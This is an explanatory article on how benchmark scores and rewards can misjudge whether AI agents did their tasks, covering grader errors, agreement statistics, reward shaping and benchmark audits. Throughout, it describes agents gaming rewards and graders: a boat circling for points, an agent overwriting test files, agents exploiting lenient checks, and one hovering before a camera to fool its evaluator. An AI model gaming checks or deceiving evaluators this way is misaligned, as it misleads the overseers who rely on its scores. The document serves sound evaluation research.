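# Judging whether an AI agent did its task when the score cannot tell

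## What a score records and what the task asks

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions in an environment, such as a video game, a web browser or a company's booking system. Some agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program issues numerical rewards and training adjusts the agent to collect more of them. Others consist of a language model inside software that lets it use tools such as a search engine or a database. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and usually publish one number per agent, called the headline metric. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that this number shapes decisions about release, funding and deployment.

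The headline score summarises many verdicts on whether the agent did its task. Some of those verdicts may be wrong, and others may correctly answer a narrower question than the one the reader has in mind.

### One request, from start to score

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to move a flight by two days. The agent looks up the reservation, reads the airline's policy, proposes a new flight, asks for confirmation and writes the change to the database. This complete attempt is called a rollout, episode or run. The trajectory is the record of what the agent observed and did, including its written reasoning if the developers keep it. The trajectory may not match the result. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that tells the customer the flight is booked, when what matters is whether the database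 holds a reservation.

A grader, which can be a program, a person or another model, turns the rollout into a score. τ-bench ("tau-bench") is a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Its grader is a program that compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have left.

In reinforcement learning, an agent gets a reward at each step, and the return is the total over the rollout. Suppose the designers of a flight-changing agent set a reward of −1 for every message, to discourage unnecessary messages, and +20 for a correct final booking. An agent that succeeds in six messages has a return of 14. One that succeeds in 25 messages has a return of −5, and one that gives up after a single message has −1, so the agent that quit scores higher than the slow agent that did the job. τ-bench gives only a single reward of 1 or 0 at the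 end of each rollout. The average over many rollouts is the pass rate, which most people read as the success rate.

### False passes and false fails

That reading assumes both task validity and outcome validity, two terms from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). Task validity holds when an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. Outcome validity holds when a positive score means the agent did the task and a negative score means it did not.

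If the booking tool crashes whenever someone changes a return flight, no agent can complete the task, so it lacks task validity. If the grader checks only for a ticket on the new date, an agent can pass by buying a second ticket and leaving the old one in place. The grading then lacks outcome validity, and the result is a false pass, meaning the grader scored a failed task as a success. A false fail is a completed task scored as a failure.

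Some real cases are harder to classify. τ-bench's airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It never changed the database, which was the correct outcome on those tasks, and it passed 38% of all the tasks, more than an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. They classify this as a problem of task validity, because the agent passed without knowing the ticketing rules. But if the task was to tell the customer why the ticket cannot be changed, this looks just as much like a false pass, because a database check cannot distinguish a proper refusal from silence.

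A rollout can be a false fail because it was never graded. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) re-examined a public leaderboard on which a general-purpose agent trailed an agent written for τ-bench by 13 points on the airline tasks that involve the database. τ-bench computes the reward only when a conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often signed off without triggering that ending. The software therefore graded only 51% of its rollouts and stored the rest as zeros. When Liu graded the missing ones under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's pass rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the two agents tied overall. But most of the rise came from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, where the rule passes any rollout that leaves the data unchanged, so the clearest false fails are the 23 ungraded rollouts in which the agent made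 the required change to the booking and still got a zero.

Wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel in the total, so many verdicts can be wrong even when correcting them changes the score only a little. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) compares the scores of 16 agents, which turn questions into database queries, before and after the benchmark's faulty annotations were corrected. On average, 16.4 verdicts per agent changed from fail to pass and 8.0 from pass to fail. The net change of 8.4 is about a third of the 24.4 verdicts that changed. The agents moved an average of five places in the ranking.

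### How grader errors reorder agents

A short formula connects the errors to the score. Let s be the true success rate, the share of rollouts in which the agent did the task. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the grader passes, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of real failures that it passes. The observed pass rate q is then

q = s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR

The left-hand term counts the successes the grader passes, and the right-hand term counts the false passes. Only a perfect grader, with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, gives q = s for every agent.

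Whether a grader overstates or understates an agent's success rate depends on how good the agent is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. This grader overstates the success rate of any agent whose true rate is below 0.75, because a weaker agent produces more failures that can be wrongly passed and fewer successes that can be wrongly failed. Above 0.75, it understates the rate. The two errors balance when the true rate is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), here 0.30 / 0.40.

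None of this would upset a ranking if the grader had the same error rates for every agent. The difference between two scores would then be the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The gap would shrink, but as long as TPR is larger than FPR the better agent would stay ahead. The trouble starts when the error rates depend on the agent:

| | True success rate s | TPR | FPR | Observed pass rate q |
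|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.36 + 0.12 = 0.48 |
| Agent B | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.315 + 0.195 = 0.51 |

Agent A succeeds at the task five points more often than agent B but scores three points lower, because B's false positive rate is ten points higher. B fails 65% of the time, so the higher rate adds 6.5 points to its score. With A's false positive rate, B would have scored 0.445 and stayed behind A.

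Differences of this size do occur. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared model judges (language models that decide whether a rollout succeeded) with expert verdicts on four web agents. One judge passed 4.7% of one agent's failed rollouts and 17.9% of another's. Li also found that using a model judge reversed the ranking of two agents on τ-bench's retail tasks. GPT-4o scored 9.0 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the database check, which was the reference, but 17.8 points above it when OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol was the judge (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

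The main problem was the judge's low true positive rate, meaning that it rejected conversations the database check had passed. The benchmark's policy tells agents not to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Every one of Claude's conversations broke that rule, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations. The database check ignores the rule, but the judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy. The judge cited the rule in 31.7% of its written reasons for rejecting Claude's successes and in none of those for rejecting GPT-4o's. The rule accounts for a large part of the problem but probably not all of it, since the judge cited something else in the other two thirds of Claude's rejections.

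The same thing can happen with plain exam questions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology questions in which a model that was ahead by 4.8 points was 12.7 points behind in one judge's raw scores.

### Measuring agreement

Anyone who knows TPR and FPR for a particular agent can solve the formula for s to correct the score. Finding these rates requires comparing the grader's verdicts with ones that people trust, which also need to be checked. The usual check is inter-rater agreement, which measures how often two raters reach the same verdict when they judge the same rollouts independently.

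The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of rollouts on which both give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because two raters who pass almost nothing will agree almost all the time whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. As Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give it,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater passes a rollout. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

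Here are two raters on 100 rollouts of a task that succeeds about half the time:

| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: pass** | 40 | 10 |
| **Rater 1: fail** | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 rollouts. Each passes half of them, so unrelated verdicts would match on a pass 25% of the time and on a fail 25% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

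Now a task that rarely succeeds:

| | Rater 2: pass | Rater 2: fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: pass** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: fail** | 5 | 85 |

Agreement has risen to 90%. But each rater fails 90 of the 100 rollouts, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. Of the 15 rollouts that at least one rater passed, both passed five. A rater who failed every rollout without looking at it would also agree with either of them 90% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

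Kirgis and colleagues published counts that show the effect on real data. People and models separately reviewed 50 airline tasks from τ-bench and flagged those they considered faulty. The human reviewers and GPT-5 each agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 of the 50 tasks. Kappa for agreement with Claude was 0.60 for the human reviewers but only 0.54 for GPT-5, because both models flagged about two thirds of the tasks and so would agree more often by chance.

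Expert verdicts are also noisy. In Li's data, two experts judged 84 web-agent rollouts and agreed on 89.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.78.

Chance agreement does not always explain a large gap between percentage agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues tested 21 model judges on pairs of chatbot answers and report that 85% agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to the benchmark's balanced labels, but balance *lowers* chance agreement, as the two tables above show. A more likely reason is that their percentage leaves out the pairs that people called ties. Kappa also combines false passes and false fails, so it cannot replace TPR and FPR in the formula.

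Evaluators who want to rank agents often report a rank correlation between the grader's ordering and a trusted one. Kendall's tau is the share of agent pairs ranked the same way in both orderings minus the share ranked in opposite ways, so 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation computed on the ranks, and it gives more weight to one agent moving many places than to several swaps between neighbours. Liu's regrading reversed 48 of the 351 pairs among 27 runs, which gives a tau of about 0.73 if there are no ties.

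A tau of that size may not show that a judge is reliable. Li's three judges of coding agents reached 0.71 to 0.79 against the test results, but the 35 agents had success rates from 20.0% to 77.6%, so most pairs were easy to order. Developers have to compare an agent with its successor, and in 11 of 60 such comparisons the judged difference had the wrong sign.

### Three questions in one number

Even a grader that makes no errors measures only what its designers chose to measure, and a pass rate tends to combine three questions: whether the agent reached the result, whether it got there acceptably, and how good the result was. Anthropic's guide describes how Descript, a video-editing company, built its tests around much the same split: "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well".

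The flight change shows that what a score records can differ from what the task asks. In a task from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, a customer wants to move a basic economy flight by two days. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, but it allows cabin changes, and it allows flight changes in the higher cabins. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model upgraded the customer first and then moved the flight. The benchmark counts only a refusal as correct, so the grader scored this as a failure.

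The customer got the new flight but had to pay for an upgrade. Anthropic gives two answers on whether the agent's method was acceptable. In the announcement, it presents the method as a legitimate solution. In the model's system card, a technical report published with the release, it describes a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions and recommends against using the airline section to compare models. The result is a false fail if the task was to help the customer within the written rules, but a correct fail if the task was to uphold what the airline meant by them.

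The choice changes rankings. After Anthropic corrected the airline tasks and their grading, including loopholes, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led the older Opus 4.1 by 70% to 63% before the correction and trailed it by 77.4% to 77.9% afterward. The exact figures call for some caution because Anthropic was correcting a test of its own models.

Two failures can also differ in quality even though both get a zero. Kirgis and colleagues contrast a coding agent that fails through a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

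Where a pass rate cannot separate these questions, evaluators use five other methods, each with its own false passes and false fails. In human rating, people read or watch a recorded rollout and score it by itself. In pairwise comparison, they pick the better of two attempts at the same task, and many such choices produce a ranking. A rubric breaks the task into written criteria, which a grader marks separately and combines by stated rules. A behavioural checklist lists observable events, such as asking for confirmation before charging a card, and a reviewer marks each one present or absent. A model judge is a language model that decides from the record whether the rollout succeeded or met given criteria, or a vision-language model that does the same and can also use screenshots.

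## When the reward total in reinforcement learning misses the task

A single reward at the end of a rollout, like the one in τ-bench, is easy to read but hard to learn from. A robot arm that has never lifted a cube gets zero on every attempt, whether it came within a centimetre of the cube or nowhere near it, so the learning algorithm gets no information about which attempts were closer. Researchers call such a reward sparse. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of robot tasks that count as successful only after the arm has reached for, grasped and placed an object.

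The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress, such as bringing the gripper near the cube. In the textbook version, the agent trains on the sum of the task and shaping rewards, while developers judge it by the task reward alone. But some environments come with a single reward function that already mixes the two, and developers can easily end up using the total reward from that function as the score.

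### Fifty points for hovering

In an invented task, a robot arm has 100 steps to lift a cube. It earns 0.5 for every step it spends near the cube and 10 for lifting it, which ends the episode. Suppose the arm reaches the cube on its first step and stays there.

| Rollout | Reward for being near | Reward for lifting | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers for 100 steps, never lifts | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Lifts at step 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
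| Lifts at step 80 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Lifts at step 100 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The arm that never does the task scores 30 points more than the arm that does it promptly. A return of 50 could also come from either a complete failure or a slow success.

The problem is that the episode ends at the lift. By lifting at step 20, the arm gets a bonus of 10 but loses the 40 points it would have earned by hovering for 80 more steps. With a bonus above 40, this lift would score higher than hovering, but the arm would still score more by delaying it. For example, lifting at step 60 would earn 20 points more than lifting at step 20, whatever the bonus.

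### Reward and fitness

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the reward an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it. In the notation that later work uses, the designer's problem is to find

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))]

Here R is a candidate reward function, A is the learning procedure that trains an agent with it, and F is that agent's fitness, such as the share of attempts in which it lifts the cube. E is the average over the randomness of training and testing, and argmax picks the reward function with the highest average. The formula does not include the agent's return under R. Doubling every reward would double that return without making the agent any better at lifting cubes.

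An agent can do poorly when its reward is the fitness itself. Singh and colleagues tested this with a simulated agent in a 6 × 6 grid that had food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, the simplest fitness-based kind, which gave a positive reward for not being hungry and zero for everything else, did very poorly. Every function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst.

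That penalty worked best at about 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agent kept its thirst satisfied far more often but gained little fitness. An agent trained on one of these functions could collect a lot of reward while going hungry.

The formula does not specify where F, the fitness measure, comes from. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses the same formula for rewards written by language models, and allows either a human operator to supply F or a system to determine it automatically. If F is itself a return, it can miss the task in the same way as the return in the cube example.

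### When shaping is safe

Designers can avoid the hovering problem by rewarding *changes* in progress instead of paying for the same progress at every step. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this is safe. The designer gives each state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher in more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task reward plus

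γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it again on leaving. Over a rollout of T steps, all the potentials in between cancel, and as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows, the shaped return G′ differs from the original return G only at the two ends:

G′ = G + γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The agent does not choose its starting state s_0. If the final state s_T has zero potential, shaping changes the return of every rollout from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of agents by average return stays the same.

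Suppose the potential in the cube task is 0.5 near the cube and 0 elsewhere, including at the end of the episode, and γ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple. The arm now earns 0.5 for reaching the cube and nothing for staying there, then loses 0.5 when the episode ends. Hovering for 100 steps therefore earns 0 in total, and lifting the cube earns 10 whether the arm does it at step 20 or step 80.

The condition on final states is easy to miss. Suppose the potential near the cube is 20, and the software sets it to zero after a lift but not when time runs out. The arm that hovers until time runs out then keeps its 20 points, while the arm that lifts the cube ends with 10.

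Bahrpeyma lists further conditions. The basic theorem assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Designers may revise it, but the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state must match the value added when it arrived. The theorem also concerns which behaviour is optimal and does not guarantee that an agent will find it. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that how quickly the agent learns still depends on the choice of potential.

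Shaping that is not potential-based can be harmless, but Ng and colleagues proved that it can also change which behaviour is best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Even potential-based shaping only preserves the best behaviour under the original task reward. If that reward measures the task poorly, the shaped reward will too.

### The boat that did not finish

The best-known real case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way,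 but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use that term for behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They treat the targets in the boat race as a shaping reward that was not potential-based, so the boat's failure resembles the hovering arm's. They also point out that the boat's behaviour in the lagoon is a success if the developers wanted to test whether a learning algorithm can maximise a given score, but a false pass if they wanted to know whether the agent can race. A better algorithm makes such false passes more likely, because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

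### Testing scores against people

Anyone who watches the boat can see that it is not racing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, describes harder cases. It introduces BIRD, a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes a reward function, an algorithm trains an agent with it, and the results guide the next version. The researchers compared six published methods and two of their own on 21 simulated robot tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing the rewards. Nearly all the methods trained 40 agents per search.

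The results support the distinction between reward and fitness. In one round on a button-pressing task, eight reward functions that all ran correctly produced agents with success rates from 0% to 89%. The researchers also measured how far the generated rewards were from each environment's own reward, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. More rounds of revision mostly did not bring the rewards closer, and closeness was almost unrelated to how well the agents did. The rank correlation between distance and performance was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another.

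Return was still useful within a single training run. Of 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped, and one of these was to keep the version of the agent with the highest return under its own reward. Another was to choose between rewards by task success.

To check whether a high score meant good behaviour, two of the study's authors rated video clips from four groups of tasks. In Meta-World, a robot arm does simple jobs such as opening a drawer. Gym MuJoCo has basic movement and balancing problems. In Assistax, a robot helps a person with tasks such as eating or scratching an itch. The HumanoidBench tasks were walking and crawling.

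Each clip showed one rollout and came with that rollout's score. The raters saw the task description but not which method had produced the agent. They rated completion (was the task achieved?) and naturalness (was it achieved the way they expected?) on five-point scales. They produced 300 usable ratings of 257 clips and set aside 13 records as impossible to judge.

The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

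| Tasks | What the score measures | Clips | Mean score | Mean human rating | Rank correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | Whether the success condition held on at least one step | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) |
| Gym MuJoCo | A physical quantity, such as distance travelled | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) |
| Assistax | Share of steps with the tool on target and the contact force meeting a set condition | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) |
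| HumanoidBench | Return, as a share of the 700 points that count as success | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) |

Scores and ratings agree well on Meta-World and much less on HumanoidBench. The Assistax interval is too wide to say with confidence how well they agree there. The HumanoidBench interval is probably too narrow, because it rests on only two tasks and the researchers had to treat the clips as independent. The low correlation on HumanoidBench may be partly due to the ratings, which were mostly near the bottom of the scale and so varied little.

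Averaging over all 257 clips hides most of the disagreement between the human ratings and the score. The mean rating was 0.21 higher than the mean score on Assistax and 0.23 lower on HumanoidBench. These differences nearly cancel, so the overall means were 0.46 for the ratings and 0.47 for the score.

Naturalness ratings correlated less strongly with the score (0.47) than completion ratings did (0.58). The naturalness correlation was 0.71 on Meta-World and 0.29 on Assistax. The raters did not judge naturalness on Gym MuJoCo. Of the 75 clips with high completion ratings, 11 had low naturalness ratings.

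### How far two raters can be trusted

The two raters' completion ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83, and their naturalness ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54. This is only weak evidence that people agree on whether a robot did something but not on whether it did it properly. Both raters saw only 24 of the clips for completion and 17 for naturalness. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.64 to 0.92 for completion and 0.08 to 0.81 for naturalness, which overlap.

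In absolute terms, the raters' scores were closer on naturalness than on completion. They gave identical ratings on 53% of the shared clips for naturalness and 42% for completion, and their ratings differed by an average of 0.49 and 0.58 scale steps, respectively. Correlations fall when ratings have little spread, so the lower correlation for naturalness need not mean that the raters had different ideas of what looks natural. Each rater was fairly consistent when an earlier clip was repeated unannounced, with correlations of 0.91 for completion and 0.71 for naturalness.

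Both raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study and were more familiar with the tasks than most people. They chose clips to cover a range of scores, so 11 out of 75 is not an estimate of how often high-scoring robots behave oddly. Two such raters can still show that a high score and bad behaviour sometimes occur together, as long as the behaviour is so odd that other viewers would be unlikely to dispute it. The researchers make essentially this argument for their HumanoidBench results.

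### High reward without walking

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines the walking task as keeping a forward velocity close to 1 m/s without falling. "Forward" means along a fixed direction in the simulated world, not the way the robot is facing. The reward multiplies terms for posture, speed and low control effort, none of which describes a gait. The paper presents its success thresholds as only a qualitative indication that the robot did the task.

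The BIRD researchers examined 67 trained agents on walking and crawling. Nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, the reward supplied with the environment, but the raters judged all nine unnatural. In the clips the researchers show, the robots flail. Across both tasks, 70 of 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters marked high confidence on every one.

Training might have found strange solutions even though normal walking would have earned as much, so the researchers wrote two robot behaviours by hand. One hops along facing backwards and the other rocks in place, and both earned a reward comparable to that of the nine agents. This is stronger evidence than the ratings because it does not depend on anyone's taste in gaits. A robot that rocks in place is not walking or crawling by any ordinary definition.

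A larger group of people has also seen a difference in movement that the return did not reflect. *Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) compared a new method for controlling a different simulated humanoid with an established one that earned similar returns. The 46 participants watched pairs of clips and broadly preferred the new method's movements. The new method's developers ran the test, and preferring one clip does not show that the humanoid in the other clip failed.

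The Assistax example is more worrying, because the robot touches a person. A robot arm trained to scratch an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward, yet at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The researchers say this is enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it is summed over 1,000 steps, so a brief, dangerous push can have little effect on the total. The robot arm did poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

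### The model judge

Some methods in the study have no access to the benchmark score. Instead, a vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, judges the trained agents from images. During the searches, it received 20 evenly spaced frames per rollout, or one every 50 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measures how far this judge and the human raters each were from the benchmark score. The raters' completion ratings differed from the score by about 0.23 on average at low, middling and high scores alike. The judge did as well as the raters on low-scoring rollouts and slightly better on middling ones, but its average difference rose to about 0.42 on high-scoring rollouts. The researchers conclude that the judge is least reliable at telling good agents from very good ones, which could limit how far a method that depends on it can improve.

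That conclusion treats the benchmark score as correct, but the same study shows how to earn a high score by rocking in place. A judge that rejected such a rollout would be more accurate, even though its verdict would be further from the score. But this cannot be the whole explanation. If the judge and the raters scored the same clips, their verdicts must have differed from each other by at least 0.19 on average in the high-scoring group, the gap between 0.42 and 0.23.

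The judge made some errors simply because it scored clips in which the camera angle hid the part of the scene that mattered. People noticed this when they inspected the clips, and the researchers rendered them again. They also found inaccurate task descriptions, which would mislead a human rater as easily as a model.

### Which side is wrong?

When raters and the score disagree on Assistax, the score is probably the better guide to whether the robot completed the task, because it used contact and force data from the simulator. The raters gave credit when they saw the robot's arm reach the patient and hold a plausible pose. From the available camera distance, they often could not tell whether the tool was touching its target, and force is hard to see on video. However, the 3-kilonewton push shows how badly a reward total can fail to reflect harm.

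An agent can learn to exploit what the camera can't show. Krakovna and colleagues describe one that was trained on human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, so the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object. The error came from the evaluator's judgment rather than a faulty reward formula.

On HumanoidBench, whether the agent succeeded depends on what the task is. If the task is to move at 1 m/s without falling, a backward hop at the right speed is a success, and the simulator measures speed far better than a person watching an awkward gait. If the task is to walk, the raters are right and the reward has a loophole. Rocking in place fails at either task.

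The raters' stated confidence was only a rough guide to which clips needed rechecking. High-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark score by an average of 0.19, medium-confidence ratings by 0.32, and low-confidence ratings by 0.27, although the intervals overlap heavily. Rechecking only the clips on which a rater felt unsure would therefore miss many of the disagreements.

The researchers recommend giving model judges the measurements that video leaves out, such as velocity when the task is about speed. These would also help human raters. For the scratching arm, it would be useful to show the highest force during the rollout as well as the average, since one hard push in 1,000 steps barely changes the average. Measurements can't settle whether hopping backwards counts as walking, so the task description has to specify whether it does before grading starts.

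## When automatic pass or fail checks misgrade agents

Most benchmarks for language model agents use a program to grade results. The program is cheap, fast and usually consistent, but it can only check the agent's result against something the designers prepared, such as a reference answer, a set of tests or a copy of the correct final state. It therefore passes wrong results that satisfy the check and fails correct results that don't.

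### Matching text

When a task ends in an answer, the grader may require the agent's text to match the reference answer exactly. If the reference is "2 hours", an agent that answers "120 minutes" fails. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. The agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five but was graded as a failure.

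Formatting causes similar errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports a manual check of 20 test environments, six of which had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Some graders required exact spacing that the instructions never mentioned.

A more lenient grader accepts any text that contains the reference answer, so "The ticket is not refundable" passes when the reference is "refundable". An agent can also pass by writing down everything it finds. Some τ-bench tasks require the reply to include specific text, which can be as short as "4". Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that output the entire database, and it passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. The empty-reply agent described earlier did almost as well on the airline tasks and passed 6% of the retail tasks, so most of these passes came from tasks where leaving the database unchanged is enough to pass.

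### Running tests

Coding benchmarks run the agent's code. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a reported problem that the developers of an open-source Python project later fixed. The agent gets the report and the old code and writes a patch. The grader runs tests that fail on the old code but pass after the real fix, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from 1,699 that engineers had reviewed.

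One SWE-bench task is to fix how seaborn, a plotting library, handles missing values when fitting a curve to x and y data. In the test data, x and y are missing from the same rows. Zhu and colleagues show a patch that drops missing values from each column separately, then raises an error if the columns differ in length. The patch passes the test, but it would raise an error on data missing a single y value.

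OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives examples of false fails. In one task, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. The tests crash if a patch solves the problem without a function of that name. In another task, the description covers only one of the three problems that the original fix addressed, but the tests check all three.

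Some graders run the agent's code and a reference version on random inputs and compare the outputs. KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics chips, works this way. One of its tasks applies softmax, a function that rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1, and then takes the average. The average is the same for any list of a given length, so code that always returns that constant passes the check just as correct code does.

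Better tests have fewer gaps, but they still have some. DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, has tests written by hand to accept any working solution. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch and reran the tests. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks, although some of the missing blocks may not have mattered much. Tests also leave out much of what makes code worth keeping. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that project maintainers would not merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.

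### Comparing the final state

Other graders inspect the database or files after the agent has finished. They wrongly fail a run when the task has several acceptable end states and the designers thought of only one. Dong and colleagues found eight such cases among 57 failed runs from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks.

False passes occur when the grader checks too little. Zhang and colleagues describe a data-processing task whose grader compares five totals but never checks which customer each transaction belongs to. A solution that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer" gets full marks.

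They also measured how often this happens on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. They made faulty versions of each reference solution by removing one step or slightly changing one value, then ran the official grader on them. The grader caught every faulty version on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected an agent that did nothing, but caught only 53% of the faulty versions on average. The remaining 24 were airline tasks in which the correct solution changes nothing in the database. On 23 of these, the grader checks only the database, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

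A check of the final state can also miss a forbidden action. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on trades of digital tokens. Its full grader checks both the final state and what the agent did along the way. Grading by final state alone passed 63 of 3,195 rollouts that the full grader rejected. In 43 of those 63, the agent had granted an approval that the task prohibited. The final-state check rejected no rollouts that the full grader accepted.

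### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues designed their checklist to help developers and users find these problems. They identified 78 benchmarks, mostly from the announcements of major AI companies between January 2024 and March 2025, and studied 17 that test agents. They built the checklist from good practices in those benchmarks, published complaints, their own experience and advice from fields such as software testing.

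The checklist has 43 items, of which 10 concern task validity, 20 outcome validity and 13 the reporting of results. The outcome items depend on the grading method. For a comparison of final states, the items cover whether the reference includes every state that a successful agent could reach, whether the grader also checks things the agent should have left alone, and whether the correct state is complex enough that a trivial change will not match it.

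The researchers applied the checklist to ten open-source benchmarks: SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Experiments then measured how much some of the flaws could change a score:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An unchanged database counts as success on some tasks | An agent that does nothing passes 38% |
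| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | The agent can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% with no task solved |
| KernelBench | Random inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by 31 points |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores extra content, and nobody validated the model judge | Scores overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

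The effects on τ-bench and SWE-Lancer are what a deliberately useless or dishonest agent could get, so they don't measure errors in the scores of ordinary agents. The KernelBench figure comes from real code, but only from the published output of one earlier project. Zhu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini write extra tests, checked them by hand and ran them on that code. Code that works for one input shape but not another is a false pass only if the task asked for general code.

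The checklist also led to a repair of CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark in which some attacks make a database pause. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting that command anywhere in its query, even if the command never ran. This had made scores 32.5% too high.

### OpenAI's two audits

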